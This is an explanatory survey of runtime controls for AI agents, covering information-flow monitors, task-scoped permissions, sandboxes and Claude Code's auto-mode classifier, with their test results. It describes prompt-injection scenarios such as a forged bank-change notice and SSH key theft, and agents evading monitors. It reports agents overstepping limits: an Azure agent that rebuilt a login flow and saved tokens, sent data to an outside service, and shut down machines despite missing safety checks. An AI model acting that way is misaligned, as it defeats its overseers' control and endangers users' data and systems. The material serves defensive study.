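Applying FORGE's rules requires knowing what each tool does. This is easy for a tool called "send e-mail" but hard for a shell, since a single command can start a script that reads any number of files and contacts any number of servers. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) approaches this problem by running each command provisionally in a disposable layer over the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds its network traffic at a proxy. From these records it infers simpler actions, such as "copy" or "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits them all, the file changes and network requests take effect. Otherwise Tether discards them.

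Each file has a confidentiality label, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and the labels persist between commands. In the paper's example, a company's inventory is Sensitive, a status report is Public, and the policy allows only public files to leave:

1. The agent uploads the report. The report is Public, so Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. The copy stays on the machine, so Tether allows this too and changes the report's label to Sensitive.
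3. The agent repeats the first command exactly, and Tether refuses it.

A fixed list of permitted commands would treat the first and third steps alike. The label also persists through any number of copies. The agent can still upload other public files after copying the inventory, because the inventory's contents never reached its model. If the agent had displayed the inventory instead, Tether would have raised the label of the agent's working memory to Sensitive and refused later uploads.

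Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. They proved that their 24-rule policy has seven general properties for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled Secret never leaves the local machine. The proofs assume that Tether correctly infers what each command did. Lean cannot prove this, so the team tested the inference with randomly generated file operations and with an AI agent told to break through. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the developers fixed gaps such as overlooked hard links, which give one file a second name.

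For the main evaluation, the researchers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Claude Code's model-based monitor stopped 91.6% of the same harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave the monitor Tether's policy as text, it stopped 89.2% of the harmful runs and 3.5% of the harmless ones.

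This comparison favours Tether, because Sistla and colleagues included only runs whose actions Tether could trace and model. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required a judgement that no monitor of this kind can make about the content of the agent's work, such as whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious. Many other runs used databases or background processes, which Tether can block but not yet follow in detail. The team also refined Tether's policy on runs from the benchmarks, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work.

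Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task had not requested, and 7 involved servers not mentioned in the task description. A person might have approved some of these. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent uses nothing from them. At a false positive rate of 4.7%, Tether would stop about 47 harmless runs for each harmful one if one run in a thousand were an attack.

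### What a monitor can guarantee

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has no information about the program's future or about what the program would have done with different inputs. A policy must therefore meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
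- If a run has broken the policy after some number of steps, no continuation can make the run acceptable again.
- If a run σ breaks the policy, there is some number *i* such that its first *i* steps, written σ[..*i*], already break it.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property: it requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and any violation can be recognised at a definite step. A policy must meet these conditions for a monitor to enforce it, but meeting them is not always enough. For example, no monitor can guarantee that a user waits at most ten seconds for a resource, because it cannot stop time from passing.

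Schneider's example of an enforceable policy is that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. From then on, it halts the program if it tries to send. FORGE and Tether enforce the same type of rule but track much more state. They return a refusal to the agent instead of ending its run, but Schneider showed that this option does not let a monitor enforce any more policies.

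A ban on leaks is not a safety property. An e-mail reveals a secret if it would have been different had the secret been different, so identifying a leak requires comparing runs, which violates the first condition. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks, such as no sending after reading, and such a rule also blocks some harmless messages. This helps explain why the strict information-flow policy caused so many AgentDojo tasks to fail. A finer policy can reduce these failures, as the provenance policy did.

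"Act as the user intended" is even harder to enforce. Users intend, among other things, that the agent finishes the job, and there is no definite step at which it has failed to do so, because it could always finish later. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

An unwanted action, such as a payment to the wrong person, happens at a definite step, but to stop it the monitor needs a test that separates wanted payments from unwanted ones. The user's request may not name an account, so policy writers have to use substitutes, such as a register of suppliers.

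FORGE's provenance policy is an advanced example of such a substitute. If the user says "delete the largest file", the policy works out from the file listing which file is largest and allows the agent to delete only that one. With this rule alone, the agent could delete that file, read the listing again, and then delete the next largest. A second rule therefore refuses a deletion if any listing the agent has received shows a different file as the largest.

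The rules did not block some other requests. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a highly rated hotel in Paris below a certain price, and the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive one for the same dates. The expensive hotel was in the trusted catalogue, and no rule compared its price with the user's limit. Without the reminder, the attack succeeded in 3 of 4,745 attacked runs. A rule about prices would block this attack, but it would not cover users who choose hotels by location or by whether they allow dogs.

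### Gaps in coverage, labels and rules

FORGE's guarantee depends on intercepting every relevant action. It covers the tool calls of several agent frameworks and two common Python libraries for web requests, but not code that opens a network connection in another way. Schneider had warned that a rule about sending messages is only as good as its definition of "send", since a large system may have many ways to send one. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) reports an automated scan of 67 agent projects that found 23,866 places where the code might do something sensitive, such as run a command or change a file. Some were behind the wrappers that agent frameworks provide. The scan found signs of a safeguard at only 12.9% of the 23,866 places. Many of the places may be harmless or protected by something outside the code, but complete coverage requires considering them all.

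Tether covers more routes because it works at the operating system level. It blocks some data transfer methods that its tracing would miss. However, the prototype can read encrypted web traffic only when it goes to simulated servers, and its tracing software is slow.

Wrong labels are a second weakness. Tether's test policy treats files as public and trusted by default, so a customer list that nobody had classified could leave the company. FORGE can also take facts from a model. Palumbo and colleagues tested this with a personal assistant that held both private and work information about a man called Alex. When his manager asked whether he was free that week, the assistant's first answer mentioned medical appointments and stress. A rule forbade giving reasons for his absence, and FORGE used a language model to check whether the answer contained any. FORGE blocked that answer, and the second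 listed only the times. If the model had missed a cleverly worded reference to the doctor, the rule would have let it through. By contrast, FORGE would release information about an unreleased product to a client only if it had a record of a vice-president's approval, however the message was worded.

Finally, people have to write the rules. The airline and the shop each needed several dozen, and *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of one evaluation because it would have needed extensive policies for each set of tasks. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, which adds strict access rules to the Linux operating system.

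Language models can do some of this work, with mixed results. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline's policy into Datalog five times and tested each version on three tasks. Two versions did as well as the handwritten policy, which passed all 15 trials, but the worst passed only 10. Most failures occurred because the model misread the airline's cancellation rules. Only customers who rely on travel insurance need an accepted reason, such as illness, but the model's rule required one from everyone.

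The researchers checked each translation by comparing it with the same model's second opinion on recorded decisions. None of the recorded cancellations should have been allowed, so the check did not catch a rule that refused too many cancellations. For similar reasons, they did not let a model write a new policy for each task, which is the approach Conseca takes.

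## Permissions that change with the task: Progent and Azure SRE Agent

Unlike FORGE, the research system Progent lets a language model write a policy for each task and revise it while the agent works. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against the current policy. Shi, He and colleagues first described the system in *Progent* in April 2025 and substantially changed its design in May 2026.

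### How Progent changes a policy

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the tool's arguments, such as a fixed value, an upper limit or a text pattern. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and sends the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something else.

Suppose the owner again asks the assistant to pay the printer's March invoice. From this request and the list of tools, the model might write the following policy:

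```
allow  find_invoice    when supplier = "printer" and month = "March"
allow  find_supplier   when name = "printer"
allow  pay             when account is in the supplier register
                       and amount <= 500
```

The assistant finds an invoice for $480 and looks up the printer's account, number 4471, in the register. The model now has the details that the request left out, and it proposes an update:

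```
allow  find_invoice    when supplier = "printer" and month = "March"
allow  find_supplier   when name = "printer"
allow  pay             when account = 4471 and amount = 480
```

Before the update takes effect, Progent compares the two policies using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a tool call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. There is none here, so the update only narrows the agent's permissions, and Progent applies it automatically.

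Now suppose the invoice contains a false notice that the printer has changed banks, and the model puts the fraudster's account into the payment rule. The solver finds a payment that the old policy would have blocked, so Progent treats the update as an expansion and holds it for approval. The developer can send such requests to a person, or have the system refuse or approve them all. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee "monotonic confinement", meaning that without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink.

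The guarantee does not cover the model's choice among calls that were already permitted. If the note in the invoice gives the account of another registered supplier, the model might narrow the payment rule to that account, and the solver would accept the change. The owner could then pay the wrong supplier up to $500.

Some tasks can't be done without expanding the policy. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. Only after opening the e-mail does the agent learn that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy has to expand to include these tools. One of the recent messages then contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Like Alice's list, this instruction reaches the agent in a message it reads and seems to justify adding a tool. CaMeL,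 which fixes its plan before reading anything, cannot do this kind of task. Progent can, but somebody has to distinguish Alice's request from the planted one.

### Results with hand-written and model-written policies

Shi and colleagues used the AgentDojo benchmark, on which Palumbo's team also tested FORGE. They also used Agent Security Bench (ASB), where the attacker can also add a malicious tool to the agent's toolset.

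Without a defence, attacks on ASB succeeded 70.3% of the time. Hand-written policies stopped them all. They allowed only tools the developer trusted, and each attack depended on the agent calling the attacker's tool, so this result follows almost directly from the rule. An earlier version of the paper also tested a hand-written policy on an agent that answers questions about medical records. Attackers planted instructions in its knowledge base to make it delete the database. The policy stopped all the attacks by forbidding the deletion tool, and the agent could then rewrite its code and complete its original task.

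When a model wrote and updated the policies, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB and from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo. Most of the ASB failures that the team examined for the earlier version involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. A model that has only the descriptions can hardly tell them apart, but the developer knows which tools came from a trusted source.

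Without updates to the model's initial policy, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. The updates therefore improved security on balance, even though they can widen a policy. In the earlier version, which used GPT-4o throughout, the initial policies for the banking tasks were often too broad, and updates cut the attack success rate from 9.7% to 2.8%. The initial policies for the Slack tasks there were too narrow, and updates raised the share of completed tasks from 61.9% to 90.5%.

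No AgentDojo attack succeeded when a careful reviewer decided on each expansion of the agent's permissions. However, this reviewer was a hypothetical user, who the researchers assumed would never open the payment tool to arbitrary recipients and would reject every malicious address.

These figures are also not directly comparable with FORGE's. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. The attacks that still succeeded against FORGE worked this way. Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the hotel listings could falsify them, and that even a person could not detect the change. Progent does not try to stop attacks that use only permitted calls, and it does not check the agent's written answers.

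Most of the added time comes from the model that manages the policy. In the earlier version's measurements, the agent itself took an average of 4.5 seconds per task, writing and updating the policy took another 8.75 seconds, and the program that enforced the policy took 0.002 seconds.

### Keeping an attacker from widening the policy

Anyone who can influence the model that writes the policy may be able to widen the agent's permissions. The earlier version of Progent had this weakness because the solver didn't check the model's updates before they took effect. To make attacks harder, the model decided whether an update was needed before it read the tool's result, but it had to read the result to write the update. When the researchers' injections also included a request to permit the necessary tools, attack success in the banking tasks rose from 2.8% to 12.5%. With four weaker models as policy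 writers, allowing updates made the agent substantially less secure than keeping the initial policy.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticised this mechanism in March 2026 because hostile tool results could lead it to relax the restrictions. The May 2026 version added the solver and the approval step. Shi and colleagues then attacked the new version, automatically approving every expansion to imitate a careless user, and found only a marginal increase in successful attacks. This result is encouraging, but the test mainly measured the policy model's own resistance to manipulation. It provides little evidence about the solver, which cannot block anything if the system approves every request.

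When a real person approves policy updates, the protection depends on their attention. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so the approver would have little to review, but people often approve things they shouldn't. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another relied on a model's review, and the rest set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

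The standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. People approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under these rules. Progent also asks the user before it expands permissions, so its perfect score with a careful reviewer probably overstates how well it would protect ordinary users.

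A fixed outer limit reduces this dependence. Progent lets operators write rules that apply to every task and that the model cannot change. If such a rule forbids payments to accounts outside the supplier register, it blocks the payment to the new bank account in the false notice even if the owner clicks "approve". It also blocks payments after a genuine change of bank until someone corrects the register, preferably after telephoning the printer.

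Another remedy is to keep all untrusted content away from the policy writer, as Conseca does. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Only What You've Signed up For*, using agents built on diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage at once and refine it over several rounds. Their system, CoDA, restricts tool names and sensitive arguments to permitted values in each round. No attack succeeded when the policies were made by hand, even if it was adapted to the defence. When a model selected the policies based on the user's trusted request, attacks still succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios. The attackers could not influence this selection, so they probably succeeded because some policies allowed too much from the start.

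### Why Microsoft rebuilt Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent helps companies keep their cloud services running. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering.) It reads alerts and logs, investigates faults and can restart or shut down machines. In August 2026, after the agent had been in production for a year, Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal explained in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* why the company had changed the agent's design.

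Constant human review made the agent much less useful, because a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". Approving only the plan leaves most of the work unchecked, because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls during a single incident and change its plan between any two of them.

The alternative was to give the agent standing credentials, which remain valid from one task to the next, and let it work alone. In the original design, these credentials were on the same machine as the harness, the tools and any code the model wrote. Microsoft describes four failures:

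- The agent's access token for GitHub, a service that hosts code, expired during a test. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens to disk for later use.
- Asked to interpret a screenshot but lacking a tool for reading images, the agent sent it to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. This was a test image, but it could have been a customer's data.
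- The agent found a password or key in a customer's code, quoted it in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead.

None of these involved an attacker. The first three led Microsoft to move the controls and credentials out of the agent's reach. The fourth is harder to prevent this way, because the agent had the authority to shut the machine down.

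### What Microsoft moved out of the agent's reach

The agent's reasoning now runs in a trusted runtime, while its tools and the code it writes run in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. The agent can read files and start processes inside the microVM. The software that supplies tools, applies policy and obtains credentials runs outside it, so the agent can no longer read or alter that software. Outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that refuses unlisted destinations. If the agent tried to send a screenshot to the text-recognition service again, the proxy would block the request.

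A list of permitted destinations does not protect credentials, however. The agent has to reach GitHub to do its work, and an attacker could use a stolen GitHub token on GitHub itself. Microsoft therefore keeps the real credentials out of the microVM. When the agent wants to upload a change to a code repository, the process works like this:

1. The standard upload program asks for credentials in the usual way and receives a handle, a placeholder that has no value by itself.
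2. The program sends its request with the handle to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call and that the request is for the authorised repository and operation.
4. If so, the proxy inserts a short-lived credential into the outgoing request. The handle expires when the request is complete.

Malicious code in the microVM could copy the handle but not use it later or for another repository. The agent would also have no reason to rebuild the login procedure, because the system renews expired tokens outside the agent's environment.

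This does not solve the problem of memorised secrets, because passwords can also appear in files and logs that the agent has good reason to read. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it, but the filter can only remove secrets it recognises.

Mehta and Agarwal describe a simple rule for actions that are authorised but may be wrong. The agent can read freely, a person must approve changes, and deletions are blocked. The rule treats a disposable test machine and a critical server alike, so Microsoft is developing a separate guard that estimates the risk from the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The guard would let low-risk actions proceed if the evidence is current, and send the rest to a person. In the shutdown case, the two missing checks should have been enough to stop the agent. The engineers call the guard the least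 settled part of their design and give no error rates for it.

### Granting and withdrawing access

A customer gives the agent access to selected resource groups, which are collections of related cloud services. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the customer also chooses between two permission levels. "Reader" is for diagnosis only, and "Privileged" lets the agent make changes.

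An agent at the lower level can still use a person's permissions for one operation. Microsoft's *Security overview* explains that the agent first tries the operation under its own identity. If it lacks permission, the system shows the details and asks for approval, then carries out the operation with the approver's credentials and does not keep them. Only users with the administrator role can approve. Expanding permissions in Progent also requires explicit consent, but the approved rule becomes part of the policy for the task rather than covering a single operation.

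Permissions for individual tool calls expire automatically, but customers can withdraw longer-term access only by removing whole resource groups, not individual permissions. A customer who no longer trusts the agent with one database may have to withdraw its access to everything else in the same resource group.

The documentation also describes an "Autonomous mode", in which the agent makes changes under its own identity without waiting for approval. This conflicts with Mehta and Agarwal's statement that every change requires human approval, so the amount of review may depend on how a customer configures the agent.

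Because a whole team may share one agent, its permissions should also depend on the caller's authority. Otherwise a junior employee could get the agent to do something that the employee is not allowed to do directly. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy. The employee might also teach the agent a habit that stays in shared memory and later affects an administrator's session. Before the model starts reasoning, Microsoft uses the caller's role to decide which tools, memories and credentials are available. The agent must never extend the caller's authority, although the environment may restrict it.

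Mehta and Agarwal report no measurements, so it is unclear how many failures the new design has prevented or how many approvals it has saved. They mention two gaps that Microsoft found and closed. In one, the agent could carry out a blocked action through another execution channel that skipped the check, which is the failure Anderson's reference monitor was meant to rule out. In the other, an external tool server could widen what its tools did after Microsoft had approved them, so a rule that allowed a tool by name would have offered little protection.

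### Authority for one task

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that exceeds its authority even though every component works correctly. The agent processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It needs the service for its work, so it tries to renew. The supplier may be approved and the amount within the limit, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody has authorised the agent to do.

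Neither the $500 limit on the bill-paying assistant nor the supplier register would stop a $300 renewal. OpenAI addresses this with task-scoped authority. When someone gives the agent a job, the system creates a task token that records who asked, which agent is doing the work and what the job covers. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for one resource and one action. If the work requires more access, the agent has to stop and request a new grant. OpenAI prefers a time-limited grant to permanently extending the agent's authority.

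This works only if software can recognise that a renewal is outside the task. The guidance does not specify a test, but the payment system could require the number of an invoice that an employee has already approved. The renewal would have no such number. If the task token contained only the description "handle supplier payments", the control would be no better than the spending limit.

Like Google and NVIDIA, OpenAI does not want a model's review to be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Such a review could still be useful for the subscription, because a model may recognise a new contract that no rule mentions and recommend sending it to a person.

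Withdrawing an agent's authority during an incident means both stopping the agent and revoking its credentials. Stopping it may leave valid tokens with other services, and revoking its credentials does not stop work already under way. OpenAI therefore wants security teams to be able to do both, then confirm that the work has stopped.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much narrower credentials reduce harmful actions. The experiment exposed five small open models to planted instructions, recorded the next tool call each model requested, and submitted that same call with different credentials. Between 8.9% and 37.8% of the models' decisions led to a harmful action with broad credentials, and none did when the credentials were limited to the task.

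The zero is partly due to the method. Hagverdiyev's scenarios specified in advance which actions each task allowed, any other action was a violation, and the narrow credentials blocked exactly those violations. A company would first have to work out the right permissions for each job, which Progent's and CoDA's models sometimes fail to do. In the experiment, the limits blocked no permitted calls, but the models reacted differently to a refusal. Qwen3 4B always continued safely, while Mistral 7B did so only about 54% of the time. No model caused harm after a refusal, but the experiment did not check whether the models finished the user's task.

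### AgentGuard and the problem of routing

AgentGuard, which researchers at Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute released in May 2026, combines written rules, checks by a language model and review by a person. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small client that intercepts each tool call and sends it to a central server. The server's rules can allow the call, refuse it or send it for review, based on the agent's identity, the tool's arguments and earlier steps in the session. For example, an operator could let the bill-paying assistant look up invoices freely but require the owner to review any payment that follows an e-mail from a stranger.

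The paper contains no experiments. Its evaluation is a table comparing AgentGuard's features with those of ten other systems, including CaMeL and Progent. The table shows that AgentGuard offers more ways to make a decision, but not whether combining them stops more attacks than rules alone or how many harmless calls it would delay.

In *Who Guards the Guard?*, Quincozes, Souza and colleagues did test such a combination, though without the human reviewer. Their system applies fixed rules to a tool's inputs and outputs, and calls a language model only if the content matches certain suspicious patterns. In 228 runs of the 19 attacks used during development, no attack succeeded, compared with 36 successes with the rules alone.

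The researchers then froze the system and wrote 42 new attacks. The same 23 succeeded against the full system as against the rules alone. None of the new attacks matched the patterns that trigger the model, so the system never called it in 744 runs, including the harmless ones. Using the model on every input and output was not much better, as 50.6% of the attacks succeeded on average and the model also damaged some harmless content. In 33 of its 744 runs, the model failed to return a valid answer, and the system let the content through unchecked.

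AgentGuard's operators also write the rules that determine which calls go to review, so an attack they did not foresee could pass without the model or a person examining it.

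## Claude Code: a sandbox, permission rules and a classifier

In Claude Code, by contrast, when no fixed rule decides whether an action is allowed, a model reviews the action before it runs. Anthropic launched this arrangement, called auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default on most plans in August. The sandbox, a separate and older control, limits what the agent's commands can access when they run.

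### The sandbox

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it changed a file or ran almost any command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox in which shell commands can run without these prompts, provided they change files only in the project's directory and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits on each command and on every script or program it starts. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

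Neither limit works well alone. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent look for the user's SSH keys, the files that let a developer log in to other computers. Without a network limit, the agent could send the keys to a stranger. It could also do so with a network limit but no file limit, by altering a program that runs outside the sandbox so that the program sends them. By default, the file limit restricts writing much more than reading. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands could read almost the whole computer, so the agent could read the keys and the network limit kept it from sending them.

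Commands reach the network through a proxy outside the sandbox, which blocks connections to unapproved destinations. The standard proxy checks the server's name but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so if the user approves a large site such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account, the agent could upload stolen data to a stranger's account. Companies can guard against this by installing their own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

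In sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, a proxy also keeps the real GitHub token out of the sandbox, much as Microsoft's handles do. The proxy checks that each upload goes to the branch chosen for the session.

On a user's own computer, the built-in sandbox leaves several gaps. It covers shell commands but not Claude Code's own file tools or its connections to outside tool servers. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can retry it outside, subject to the ordinary permission check. In the May 2026 version, if the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it unless an administrator had changed the setting. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that users also have to turn the sandbox on.

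### Approval fatigue

The user had to decide on each action outside the sandbox. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands. This loss of attention is usually called approval fatigue.

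Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Auto mode is meant mainly for these users.

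### One command through auto mode

One case in Anthropic's log of internal incidents began when a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, such a command goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code compares the command with the user's permission rules. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and an "allow" rule lets it run. Suppose that no rule matches.
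2. Claude Code checks whether the action only reads or searches. Such actions run at once, but a deletion doesn't qualify.
3. Edits to files in the project directory also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control. Deleting branches on a server is not such an edit, so the command goes to the classifier.
4. In its first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block in case of doubt. It flags the deletion.
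5. In the second stage, the model receives the same text with an instruction to reason carefully. It applies a list of more than 20 block rules and their exceptions, then considers what the user authorised. The deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the classifier blocks it.
6. The agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get round the block. It could delete only the local branches, or ask.

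The user can override most blocks, but only by naming the action. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history with a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits how often a hijacked or persistent agent can try again, which matters because repeated attempts can succeed. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites EvasionBench, a benchmark in which each task requires something that a monitor forbids. With three tries per task, the agents got round the monitor on up to 88% of the tasks, although nobody had told them to.

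An unattended run may have no user to ask. The March 2026 version ended such a run when the run reached either limit. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, the blocked action still didn't run but the agent kept working. A wrong block is now less disruptive, but an unattended agent can keep trying to find a version of the action that the classifier allows.

### Rules that the model cannot override

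Fixed rules can also weaken the classifier. A user who is tired of prompts may have allowed every command that starts with "python". The classifier would then never receive the commands most capable of damage, since a Python script can do almost anything, including delete branches. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that allow all shell commands, any script in a general programming language, or any script started through a package manager. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, still apply. Anthropic admits that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

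Deny rules remain in force too. Claude Code checks them before it calls the classifier, so neither the model nor a persuasive message can override them. An administrator can also write "hard" prohibitions for the classifier, which it must apply whatever the user says. Anthropic calls these prohibitions unconditional, but a model has to interpret their wording, so they don't offer the same certainty as a deny rule.

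A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". The classifier will enforce it, even if its default rules would allow the action. But Claude Code shortens the record of a long conversation, which may remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold. However, deny rules match the wording of a command, so the agent may be able to get around one by writing the same command differently.

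The two layers fail differently. If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action, unlike the system Quincozes's team tested.

### What the classifier does not receive

Anthropic designed the classifier to receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the session record, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls.

Anthropic wants the classifier to consider only what the agent does, because the agent's explanations could mislead it. For example, to justify deleting something, an agent might write that the user had approved it earlier, and the classifier may treat that claim as true.

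Tool results may contain an attacker's text. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent follows it. The classifier never receives the file, so the file can't influence it. But the classifier does receive the command that sends the passwords, and nothing in the user's request justifies that command. Chrome's User Alignment Critic works on the same principle.

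Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or results, it often can't identify where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", for example, the classifier can't check whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions. Without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

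Anthropic has since given the classifier more context. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. This file is often stored in the project, so a stranger may have written it if the project was downloaded from the internet. Anthropic doesn't let the classifier take its settings from project files for this reason, and the same concern seems to apply to CLAUDE.md.

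The agent itself still reads every tool result, so a separate probe scans the results first and adds a warning if they seem to contain an attack. The probe doesn't block anything, so its effect depends on whether the agent acts on the warning.

### The tests of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second was real cases of the agent overstepping that an employee or a later check had caught. For the third, Anthropic generated attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

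| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage has flagged. It can release them but can't stop an action that the first stage let through, so it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. In these tests, it released about 95% of the harmless calls, 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the first stage had flagged.

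With the first stage alone, Claude Code would block about one harmless call in 12, and many users would probably go back to skipping all checks. With both stages, it blocks one in 250. A false alarm also causes little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, nine of which were misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had authorised. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

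Anthropic concluded that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip every check, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review each action.

### Unclear requests and hidden effects

Independent researchers soon tested auto mode on 128 prompts about managing software systems (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*). Each prompt made the user's goal clear but not the exact target, the scope or the acceptable risk, so it was unclear what the user had consented to. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those it should have blocked.

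Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files in the project. Among the other 160, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Auto mode did worst on requests to clear away leftover resources, where it missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agent edited the files that record the system's state, which had the same effect.

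Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Anthropic has since added many block rules, so the rates may have changed. But in November the classifier still didn't check most edits to project files. The main exceptions were protected files, such as the agent's own settings.

A command may also do more than its text suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for deleting temporary files. A project file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes, so it may remove only temporary files in one project but also the source code in another. A classifier that receives only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

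To measure this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Auto mode allowed the harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers used Claude Code's own rules but ran an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than Anthropic's model.

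Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which used the same model. Caper first runs each command in a container without network access, then gives the model the user's request and a short report of the changed files and attempted connections. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the container to its earlier state. In one test, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command.

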